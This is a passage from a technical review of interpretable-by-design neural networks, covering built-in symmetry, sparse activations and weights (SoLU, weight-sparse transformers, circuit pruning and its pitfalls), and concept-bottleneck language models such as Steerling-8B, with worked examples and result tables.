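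These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Brehmer and colleagues. If imperfect symmetry accounts for 2% of the loss, building in the symmetry should not halve the loss. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the discrepancy. Shen and colleagues also measure only the asymmetry left in a trained network, whereas a network with built-in symmetry may learn everything else differently. The advantage may also have come from the symmetric transformer's use of geometric objects to represent positions, directions and motions, which Brehmer and colleagues suggest lets it express free movement and gravity with very little computation. Their experiment did not separate the effect of this representation from that of symmetry, so it is open to the same misattribution as the Hamiltonian networks.

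#### Which symmetries a transformer learns easily

Rotation may also be unusually easy to learn from data. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to recognise three-dimensional objects from sets of points, varying the number of transformed copies of each object in the training data. The model learned to ignore shifts and changes of scale from few copies, and rotations and reflections from somewhat more. Combinations of these were harder. It did worst on transformations that change angles, such as stretching an object along one direction, and still did worse on these when trained on many more copies.

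Attention is part of the explanation. A transformer computes how strongly two points interact from a weighted product of their coordinates. With suitable weights, this is the ordinary inner product, which depends only on the points' lengths and the angle between them, so rotating both points together doesn't change it. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 1, and it is still 1 after a quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1). A shear that moves each point sideways by its height leaves (1, 0) in place but moves (1, 1) to (2, 1), which changes the inner product to 2. In a transformer trained on 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention pattern hardly changed when Santos-Escriche and colleagues rotated new objects.

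The transformer also handled shifts, rotations and changes of scale larger than any in training, although shifts were the hardest. This is more encouraging than the earlier failures on unseen orientations, but the task was easier because the network only had to classify an object as one of ten kinds, while the earlier models had to predict how a whole scene would move.

### Does scale always beat hand-built structure?

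The computer scientist Rich Sutton made a general case against built-in structure in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could use growing computing power, eventually overtook those systems. If the argument holds for interpretability, models with readable structure will fall behind models without it.

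The river results are evidence against imposing detailed structure, but only weak evidence against imposing a single general law. The traditional models, which specify how soil and groundwater behave, scored 0.07 to 0.12 below an ordinary LSTM, while imposing conservation alone lowered the score by at most 0.02. Frame and colleagues recommend imposing as few physical constraints as possible when accuracy is the aim, unless a constraint supplies information that the data lack. The results for mechanical systems are similar, since the assumption that held up was the simplest one.

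Brehmer and colleagues' results fit the argument less well, because the advantage of built-in symmetry persisted across a thousandfold range of compute. But they used at most about a millionth of the compute used for the largest language models of the time, so the range is too small to settle the matter. Even their ordinary transformer had structure built in. It ignored the order in which it received the pieces of a scene, and it moved each object as a rigid whole, which improved predictions substantially. Neither assumption slowed the model much. Developers have tended to drop structure that takes a lot of compute to run and is easy to learn from data, such as rotational symmetry in molecules.

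The harm from dropping a conservation constraint depends on what the model is for. Someone forecasting next week's river level would hardly notice that a model fails to conserve water. But Frame and colleagues point out that a simulation of the whole Earth system would be useless without conservation, because small unexplained losses could eventually remove all the water from the global cycle.

Training on rotated examples rewards a network for being symmetric, so an unconstrained network learns most of the symmetry anyway. An unconstrained language model gets no comparable reward for having internals that people can read. It may still develop some readable structure, as the transformer did with its attention to inner products, but in that case the researchers knew from the mathematics of rotation what to look for. A developer who compares models only on accuracy would give up readable structure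 even for a gain as small as the 0.02 in the river models, and nobody would notice the loss until they tried to read the model.

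## Language models with sparse weights or sparse activations

Designers can help make a language model's internals readable by limiting how many parts of the network take part in each computation, a constraint called sparsity. This should discourage superposition without requiring a list of human concepts, but someone still has to work out what each remaining part represents.

### Making neurons compete

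An ordinary MLP applies a simple function to each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with SoLU, a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax assigns most of its total to the largest values, so multiplying each value by its softmax output leaves a feature on a single neuron almost unchanged but shrinks a feature spread over several. This discourages superposition but doesn't prevent it, because suppressed values become small but don't reach zero.

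In early experiments, SoLU made neurons look much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each one and divides the results by the standard deviation. With it, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

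The two inputs below show what the extra step does. Both add up to 4, but the first has the whole total on one neuron and the second has it split between two.

| Input | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.88, 0.88, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

After SoLU, the largest value in the first row is more than four times the largest in the second. Normalisation gives both rows the same overall size, so later layers can use the spread-out feature about as easily as the concentrated one.

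Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in their trained models. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples, informally and without blinding, and found that when the neuron was only weakly active, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before it. The team also treats it as circumstantial evidence for superposition that performance recovered when the network could again spread features over several neurons.

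Their readability test used the values before normalisation, where the suppressed features are hard to see. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and looked for one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. At 64 layers, the figures were closer, at 42% and 33%. The team later became more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. An overseer who read only the clear cases could wrongly believe they understood the whole layer.

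### Setting almost every weight to zero

Barez and colleagues see this outcome as a reason to constrain the whole network, since a local constraint leaves the incentive for superposition in place. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried this by removing most of the connections between neurons. (This team worked at OpenAI and is not the group behind the survey of intrinsic interpretability.)

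Researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights in each matrix that were largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero. For example, if two weights may remain, (0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). This projects each matrix onto the nearest one with the permitted number of nonzero weights. The limit started loose and tightened over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A separate, milder limit on activations allowed one in four to be nonzero.

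Each neuron in a model with sparse weights can read from and write to only a few positions in the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many positions would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training favors compact representations.

The team also tried penalising the number of nonzero weights, which gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. When the penalty was strong, all the weights often went to zero and the network stopped learning, until the researchers capped the penalty's effect.

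One part of the model is dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow another. Without it, the sparse weights would have had to memorise these frequencies. The table is an unconstrained path through the model, but it is fairly harmless because each entry has a simple meaning.

#### Finding the circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to measure how simple the models had become. In each task, the model must choose between two continuations of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to tell from a variable's first use whether it holds a set or a string.

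For each task, a search procedure removed as much of the network as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. The procedure removed very small units called nodes, such as one neuron or an MLP's reading of one position in the residual stream, by fixing each at its average value over the training text. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them, called edges, formed the circuit.

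The researchers then did the opposite and removed only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. By this test, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks. Dense models with the same overall loss had circuits about 16 times larger on average. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and simplified its circuits.

### Reading two circuits

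Small circuits can still be incomprehensible, so the team studied three by hand, spending about a day on each. The team chose these three because they looked simple.

An attention layer contains several heads, which move information between tokens. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies each token's value by its share and adds up the results.

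The circuit for closing a string works as follows:

1. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first MLP becomes active for either type of mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The query at the end of the string is constant, so most of the attention goes to the opening mark.
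3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, which copies the type of mark to the end of the string.
4. A positive value makes a double mark more likely as the next token, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task. Only some of the nodes kept a single meaning across all the training text.

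Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

This method can fail on longer texts, because the same number of brackets gives a lower average. If the threshold is 0.07, the circuit correctly distinguishes nested from flat lists in a 20-token text, where two opening brackets give an average of 0.10 and one gives 0.05. But in a 40-token text, two opening brackets also give 0.05, so the circuit misclassifies the nested list as flat.

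Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and the unpruned model did. They also made the model close a flat list twice by placing unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. The successful prediction is better evidence for their reading of the circuit than the circuit's small size, because the prediction concerned inputs outside the original task and held in the unpruned model.

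The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. The team simplified it by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition. The circuit's six main components have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task. OpenAI acknowledges in its plain-language account, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that large parts of these models remain uninterpreted.

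### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

Fixing nodes at their averages is a fairly lenient test of faithfulness. Causal scrubbing is stricter. It replaces the values of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values taken from other text, and it swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is correct, neither change should affect the result. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do not fully pass, and that even the first change was a much harder test than fixing nodes at their averages.

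A replication in February 2026 showed that pruned circuits can be misleading. A researcher trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and tested them on three tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense ones. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

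The researcher then invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name. A competent language model would not do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted the correct word more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the real version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning had apparently created a behaviour that the original model did not have, through the selection of which parts to keep.

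Pruning also changed the role of some nodes. One node in the circuit for punctuation distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not indicate which kind of sentence it was. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the full model it concentrated on the name. The pruned version still worked because pruning had kept only values that were large at names and tiny elsewhere. The circuit therefore did not show how the full model finds the name.

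The most serious failure occurred on new inputs. In one task, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", whichever matched the first name. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second.

The full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied only on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences, because they had captured a rule that fits the pruning examples but doesn't match the model's behaviour on other sentences.

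These results do not carry over directly to the OpenAI circuits. The replication removed nodes by setting them to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Its author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although even matching a pronoun would have taken about 100 nodes that way. The author blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion against sparse training.

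Normalisation contributes to the problem, as it did with SoLU. Removing most of the network shrinks the activations that reach the final normalisation step, which then scales them up. The few remaining nodes can therefore have more influence than they had in the full model. When the replication held the scaling at its original level, the circuits grew much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so this change alone did not fix pruning.

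In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse version of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI language model, and extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of them, removing the circuit barely reduced performance or even improved it. Their model was much less sparse than OpenAI's sparse models, with about a third of its weights nonzero, so the result may not apply to the sparsest models. But it shows that training with sparse weights does not guarantee that pruning will find the parts responsible for a task.

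### When a single weight matters

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters. Each description was a short Python test, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

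They scored a description by restoring the removed weight only where the test was true, and then only where it was false. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the test is true leaves an increase of only 0.0001, the description accounts for 90% of the effect. A good description had to account for at least 75% of the effect and apply to no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight where the test was false had to recover at most 25%.

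The researchers checked each description on new text. The last column of the table counts only weights that scored reliably high across ten separate samples.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models give the fairest comparison because both came from the February replication and had the same architecture. Sparse training raised the reliable share about sixfold. This increase supports the view that the replication found a fault in pruning rather than in sparse models.

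Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation, because zero weights are trivially easy to interpret. But zero weights do no computation, so explaining them adds little to an account of how the model works. Even in the best model, only 15% of the nonzero weights had a reliable description, rising to about a quarter among the weights with the largest effects.

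Some descriptions may be missing only because the method could not express them. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when the test could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the test could also use the previous eight tokens. A short Python test also cannot easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the percentages are probably too low.

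The larger limitation is that the descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. The new samples also came from the same kind of text as the originals, so nobody yet knows whether the descriptions hold for other kinds of text.

### Keeping exactly K neurons active

SoLU was meant to make neurons readable by shrinking weak activations, but normalisation amplified them again. In *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), each MLP keeps its K largest activations at every token and sets the rest to exactly zero, so normalisation cannot amplify them. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, and only eight are active at each token.

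In the readability test, a language model read the passages that most strongly activated a neuron and described what they had in common. Using only that description, it then had to identify which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table shows each model's average score over 100 neurons.

| Model | MLP neurons per layer | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
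| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Adding neurons without limiting their activity helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from sparsity. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense one to reach the same loss.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to see how the cost depends on the limit. If M is the number of neurons divided by 256, the loss roughly follows

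loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Going from 64 active neurons to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, an increase of about 3%. To cancel this, the width M must grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3. So once a model is sparse, making it much sparser takes only a moderate increase in width. The formula does not cover the first step from a dense model to a sparse one. Very wide models also wasted capacity. At the largest width with eight active neurons, 23% of neurons were almost never active.

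The neurons combined into small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability, and removing them cut it to about a fifth. One of the eleven represented hunger, and setting its value far below zero made "eat" much less likely. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the analysis on 15 other prompts. For 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer preserved 95% of the probability, with a median of 12.

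These circuits contain only MLP neurons. The attention heads had no sparsity constraint and kept running in full, so the circuits don't explain how information moved between words. The researchers also zeroed the neurons outside the circuit, the kind of ablation that gave misleading results in the February replication.

#### What the small model can and cannot show

The model has five layers and was trained only on short children's stories. Its neurons respond to concepts such as loud noises, verbs about planning, and the moral at the end of a story. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a model this small can't do abstract reasoning or hold broad knowledge. SoLU's benefit shrank sharply in the largest model tested with it, so a high score at five layers is weak evidence that a large model would also score well.

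The small model is more useful for studying superposition. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has 8,192. Each dense neuron combined roughly 150 sparse ones. One mixed words for parts of the body, verbs that follow "they", and expressions of time. In this case, compressing readable neurons into a smaller space produced unreadable ones, as the superposition account predicts.

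Researchers can also use the sparse layer to test post hoc methods, because they know which units it uses. A sparse autoencoder, a common tool that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few learned directions, recovered the layer's true directions with an average similarity of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. The autoencoder scored lower even though the layer's output was a sum of a few directions, as the method assumes.

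### The cost of sparse weights and ways around it

Weight-sparse models need far more compute than models with sparse activations. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They also had difficulty scaling past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable. Leading language models have many thousands of times as many weights.

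Hardware is part of the problem. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its units for dense matrix multiplication, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Matrices with scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the fast units. Gao and colleagues expect better code to help, but argue that even specially designed chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because the extra wiring would take up space. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models with scattered weights.

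The researchers suggest using sparse models to study dense ones, and tried connecting the two with "bridges". A bridge translates the activations at one layer of a dense model into those of a sparse model, and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same result.

The researchers tested this with a string that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they found the value that represented the type of mark and worked out how it would change if the mark were single. They used the bridge to translate that change and applied it to the dense model, whose probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, and the researchers call the results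 preliminary. The tests show that the two models share some usable information, but not that the sparse model accounts for everything the dense one does.

#### Making an existing model sparse

Designers can also start with a dense model and make it sparse. Yan and colleagues replace a weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices. This creates intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. Researchers can switch these units on and off as they would neurons.

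When the team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the small errors added up and the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the remaining nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 reached by their model trained with sparse weights from scratch. The conversion took 21 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for sparse training. The 21 million excludes GPT-2's original training, so the comparison is fair only if the dense model already exists. The converted model's circuits also passed the removal test on all four tasks, including the two that the sparse-trained model had failed.

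The method has not yet had a comparable test on a large model. Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. They caution that the new units can interact and may not each have a single meaning. The original model was not trained to be readable, so dividing its weights into sparse pieces may still leave some that nobody can interpret.

Attention can also be made sparse in an existing model. Ordinary attention gives every available token a share of attention above zero, so information can pass through connections that look negligible. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version in which shares can be exactly zero. The method starts with a trained language model and trains it further to use fewer connections between tokens while keeping its predictions as good as before.

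Barez and colleagues report that models with many attention connections removed perform almost as well as the originals, which suggests that many of these connections are redundant. Tracing how one feature influences another also takes fewer intermediate steps in these models. The remaining connections show which words information passes between, but identifying that information still requires understanding the features involved.

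## Language models that predict through named concepts

Researchers still have to work out what each part of a sparse model represents. Designers can avoid this by choosing and labeling the concepts first, then training the model to predict through them. However, the model may learn to use a concept for something other than what its label describes, or to predict without using the concept.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

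Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. Its first part converts an input into values for a list of named concepts, and its second part predicts the answer from those values alone. For example, a bird classifier might estimate whether a bird has a red breast and a short beak, then choose the species from these estimates. If the second part is linear, each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept values, and its terms show how much each concept contributed. Training uses one loss for the concepts and one for the answers, so it needs labels for both.

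In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues described leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its label doesn't mention, in models that predict through named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Suppose its value is 0.95 for reports on men's matches, 0.85 for reports on women's matches and below 0.1 for everything else. If values above 0.5 count as sport, the concept is always right. But a later layer can predict "he" when the value is above 0.9 and "she" when it is between 0.5 and 0.9. Lowering the value from 0.95 to 0.85 changes the predicted pronoun, so the model does use the concept, but the label describes only part of what the concept encodes.

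Training for accuracy encourages leakage because the extra information lowers the prediction loss. Koh and colleagues addressed this by training the two parts separately and giving the second part the true concept labels. Both kinds of match report have a true label of 1 for this concept, so the second part cannot learn to use it to tell them apart.

A strict bottleneck may also discard information that the task needs but the concept list lacks, as Gao and colleagues point out in their survey of intrinsic interpretability. This is the main reason to expect that restricting a model to interpretable features will make it perform worse. The argument is stronger for predicting general text than for identifying bird species, because the next word can depend on almost anything.

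Designers have responded by loosening the bottleneck. Some represent each concept with a list of numbers, which can express finer distinctions but also allows more leakage. Others add an unlabelled path beside the concepts and train the model to keep concept information out of it.

Early language models of this kind were built for narrow purposes. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes models for classifying and generating text. The classifiers performed about as well as ordinary models and sometimes better, and the generators let users detect harmful content and steer the output. But the concepts were specific to each task. For a set of news articles, they covered categories such as world, sport, business and technology news. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applies the same idea to models that generate proteins.

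### A library of 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, extends the approach to general text. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. It is a diffusion model that generates text one block of 64 tokens at a time. The tokens in each block start out masked, and the model can fill them in any order.

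Guide Labs found no existing concept list broad enough for general text, so it generated one. A language model tagged 44 million passages with short phrases, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. A language model named the groups. Nearly all of the final 33,732 labels describe topics, while about 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 concern alignment. Another model then applied these labels to the whole training corpus of about 11 billion passages.

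The quality of these labels limits what the concepts can mean. A language model rated how strongly each assigned concept was present in passages kept out of the labelling model's training. The ratings averaged 2.94, where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present.

The names did better in a small human study, where participants saw only the words most associated with a concept and rated how well several names fitted them. Across 34 concepts, the library's own names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged at most 2.72. In an earlier round with 100 concepts, participants judged the words to form a recognisable concept in only 55% of responses.

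### An exact sum

Steerling-8B keeps the transformer's layers and adds a concept module after the last one. In an ordinary model, the final hidden state, here a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, goes straight to the output layer. For every possible token, that layer multiplies the hidden state by a list of weights and adds up the products to get a score. The concept module first splits the hidden state into three parts:

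hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each known concept has a label, an activation between 0 and 1, and a learned direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. The known part is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation. The unknown part is the same kind of sum over about 101,000 unlabeled concepts, and the residual is whatever remains.

Because the output layer is linear, each score splits into the same three parts. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 2), and the weights for the word "goal" are (1, 0.5). The score is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The table shows two ways to split this score.

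| Part | First split | Contribution to score | Second split | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | (1.5, 1) | 2 | (−2, 4) | 0 |
| Unknown concepts | (1, 1) | 1.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Residual | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (5, −2) | 4 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4 | (3, 2) | 4 |

The known contribution divides further. In the first split, "football" might supply 1.8 of the 2 points and "match reports" the other 0.2.

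Both splits are exact, although the second is useless for explaining the score. The model calculates the residual by subtracting the other two parts from the hidden state, so the three parts would add up to the hidden state even if the concept directions were random. The additive split is therefore a hard constraint that holds on every input, but it guarantees only that the parts add up. With the residual included, the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without the module, so nothing forces the model to pass information through the concepts when it is in use.

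A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, likens the module to a sparse autoencoder attached to the final hidden state. The arithmetic is similar, but Steerling-8B's training also shapes the hidden state to suit the concepts, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained on a finished model. The post also objects that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts driving its decisions.

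The earlier design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had a real bottleneck, because it sent only the known and unknown parts to the output layer. Madsen and colleagues later compared models with and without a residual and found a large enough difference in capability to keep the residual. This supports the argument that forcing everything through a set of concepts lowers performance, even when most of the concepts have no labels and can represent anything useful.

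### The penalties that give the parts meaning

Three soft constraints push the model toward splits like the first one in the table. The concept loss compares the known activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model combines the activations *a* of its tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this is 0.928. One strong activation is enough to make the value high, so the loss doesn't determine where in the passage the concept should be active.

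The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever the correct known concepts leave out of the hidden state. If both sets of concepts matched their targets perfectly, the residual would be zero.

The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, to stop the unknown concepts from duplicating the labelled ones. It detects only linear relationships. For example, if a known value is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and an unknown value is its square, their correlation is zero, even though the first value determines the second. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the output layer is linear. That makes sense for dividing a score between the two parts, but a low loss does not prove that they carry different information.

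Training also randomly sets some of the residual to zero (dropout) so that the model can't depend on it. The rate was 10% in the main training run and 30% in a shorter second stage.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues adapted Koh and colleagues' remedy. At the start of training, the model always used the true labels in place of its own known activations, which were still unreliable. The share of true labels then fell to half. In the second stage, which used 150 billion tokens, it fell to zero, because no true labels are available when people use the model. From then on, the prediction loss could again reward activations that carried extra information, and mainly the concept loss opposed this. In the "sports" example, the concept loss would barely change between 0.95 and 0.85.

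The module's concepts must overlap, although Madsen and colleagues write that it avoids superposition because each concept has its own direction. The directions of the 33,732 known concepts can't all be at right angles in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and those of the roughly 101,000 unknown concepts share only 256 dimensions, to save parameters. The second stage introduces a hard limit of 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token, which reduces the interference.

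### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model by five conditions, which correspond closely to use, meaning and coverage.

| Condition | What it requires | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output | Use |
| Agreement | Their stated contributions predict what happens when someone changes them | Use |
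| Validity | Training prepared the model for such changes | Use |
| Interpretation | Each label accurately describes what its concept encodes | Meaning |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the model reports the rest | Coverage |

The additive split ensures nativeness and agreement for a concept's direct effect on a score, as long as the residual stays fixed when someone changes the concept. Validity is the reason for choosing a diffusion model. Its training constantly replaces words with masks, so masking a word in the prompt to measure its effect gives the model the kind of input it was trained on. Interpretation depends on the penalties and the quality of the labels.

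The interpretable part of the model covers only the final score. The transformer that computes the concept activations holds about 96% of the parameters and is as hard to interpret as any other. If a concept labelled "fraud" becomes active, the sum shows how it affected the next word but not why it became active. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. Guide Labs likewise calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model" in a summary published with the study, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

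### How much of the prediction goes through named concepts

After the second training stage, 87.6% of the prediction went through the concept module. Madsen and colleagues calculate this share by adding the absolute values of the known and unknown contributions, then dividing by the sum of the absolute values of all three contributions. In the first split of the "goal" example, the share is (2 + 1.5)/4 = 87.5%.

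The figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it would be the same whether the known concepts supplied nearly all or almost none of it. This matters to an overseer because only the known concepts had a meaning before training. Ignoring the signs of the contributions can also exaggerate the concepts' role. If the known concepts contribute +10, the unknown ones −10 and the residual +1, the concepts' share is 20/21, or 95%, even though their contributions cancel and the residual determines the score.

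Researchers have to interpret the unknown concepts post hoc, although the model was trained to use them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them based on the tokens each one promotes most. Some respond to British spellings, numbers written as words or typing errors. On a measure of coherence, the known concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45 and the unknown ones between 0.20 and 0.30.

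Removing the residual is a better test of whether the model depends on it. When Guide Labs released the model, it reported that this removal had only a small effect on several benchmarks (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). The result suggests that the known and unknown concepts together carry most of the information needed for those benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, which would hardly affect an average score. As with the hybrid river models, a control model trained with shuffled labels would help by showing how high the share can be when the labels mean nothing.

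The study's low concept loss of 0.002 also needs careful interpretation, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In Guide Labs' tests, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs reports a more informative result in its release announcement, a detection score (AUC) of 96.2%, which means that the model nearly always gives a concept a higher value in a passage that contains it than in one that doesn't.

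The table shows how three measures changed during training. A language model judged how well each concept's label matched the words the concept promotes.

| Measure | After main training | After second stage | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prediction through concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Overlap of known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
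| Match between concepts and labels, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The overlap almost doubled when the model learned to follow instructions, even though training still penalised overlap. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may appear differently in conversations than in ordinary text. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume a soft constraint will remain as effective through further training.

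### Whether the capability cost grows with scale

Madsen and colleagues also trained four families of smaller models to measure how much the concept module worsens performance. Two families predict text from left to right and two use diffusion, and one family of each type includes the module. For each family, they trained several model sizes at each of four compute budgets, found the lowest loss at each budget, and fitted a curve in which loss is proportional to compute raised to an exponent. A second fit estimates a floor, the loss that a model would approach with unlimited parameters and data. The brackets show 90% confidence intervals.

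| Family | Loss exponent | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right, ordinary | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left to right, with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

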